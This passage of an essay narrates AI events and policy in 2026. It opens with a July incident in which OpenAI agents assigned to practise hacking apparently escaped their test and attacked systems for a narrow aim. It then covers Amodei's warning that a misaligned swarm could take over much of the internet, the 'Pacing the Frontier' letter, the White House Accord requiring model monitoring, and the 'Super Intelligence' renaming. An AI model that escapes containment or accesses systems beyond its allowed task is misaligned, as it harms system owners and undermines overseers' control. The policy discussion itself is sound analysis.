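Some of it fits neither picture. Fictional machines usually have one will, whether there is one HAL or a million robots, but some 500 of these agents didn't join in. Those that did had a very small aim, like a pupil who burgles the school to read the marking scheme. OpenAI had asked the agents to practise breaking into systems, so an attack was much closer to their assigned task than it would have been for an agent booking flights. People had also failed to close off the test as intended. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the possibility of "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they used the opportunity as they did.

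Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July incident supports his claim about how such a swarm might behave. His claim about its capability is a guess, though he sees unreleased models. He also competes with OpenAI.

### Pacing the frontier

Altman said on a podcast that people might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief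 scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down in case it became necessary, without asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

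Companies that want to slow down are free to do so, but Axios calls their difficulty a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but it gains by racing if its rivals slow down and loses by holding back if they race. Butler's treatise in *Erewhon* made the same point about everyone who uses machinery.

Amodei's September essay went beyond the letter by calling for an immediate slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because using the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying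 human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so the extra time would be useful.

This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause is for. It also puts the right time to slow down after Anthropic had reached the front of the field. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

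Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay on the slowness of legislation, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

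### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. In its statement, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Good had expected a summit between an American machine and a Russian one.

Four days later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign. The page-long document calls on companies to monitor their models, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to have a board committee oversee everything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI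 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

One clause, which recalls the events of July, commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *WarGames* had prompted Reagan to ask about computer security, whereas the Accord's drafters had real incidents to work from. But none of the Accord's four layers limits how capable a model may become, or how quickly.

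The same day, Trump signed the order on terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a White House statement that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. This is historically wrong, because McCarthy and Minsky proposed in 1955 to simulate every feature of intelligence, including self-improvement, which is more than any company had achieved by 2026.

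Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning for now as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so programs that recommend films or play chess count as Super Intelligence in official American usage. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to the president, but only Congress can change the statute.

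In November, Amodei returned to the older meaning of the problem, which he called recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He was probably the first head of a leading AI company to ask for a law against Good's intelligence explosion. He still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was itself racing to superintelligence, and that its example encouraged others both to race and to be careful. Amodei had partly conceded this, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

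Trump kept campaigning for the word. In October he called people who still said "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image, which voters had made clear in that month's elections. The Commission would probably have to weigh the costs and benefits before issuing a binding rule, and companies could challenge the rule in court as compelled speech.
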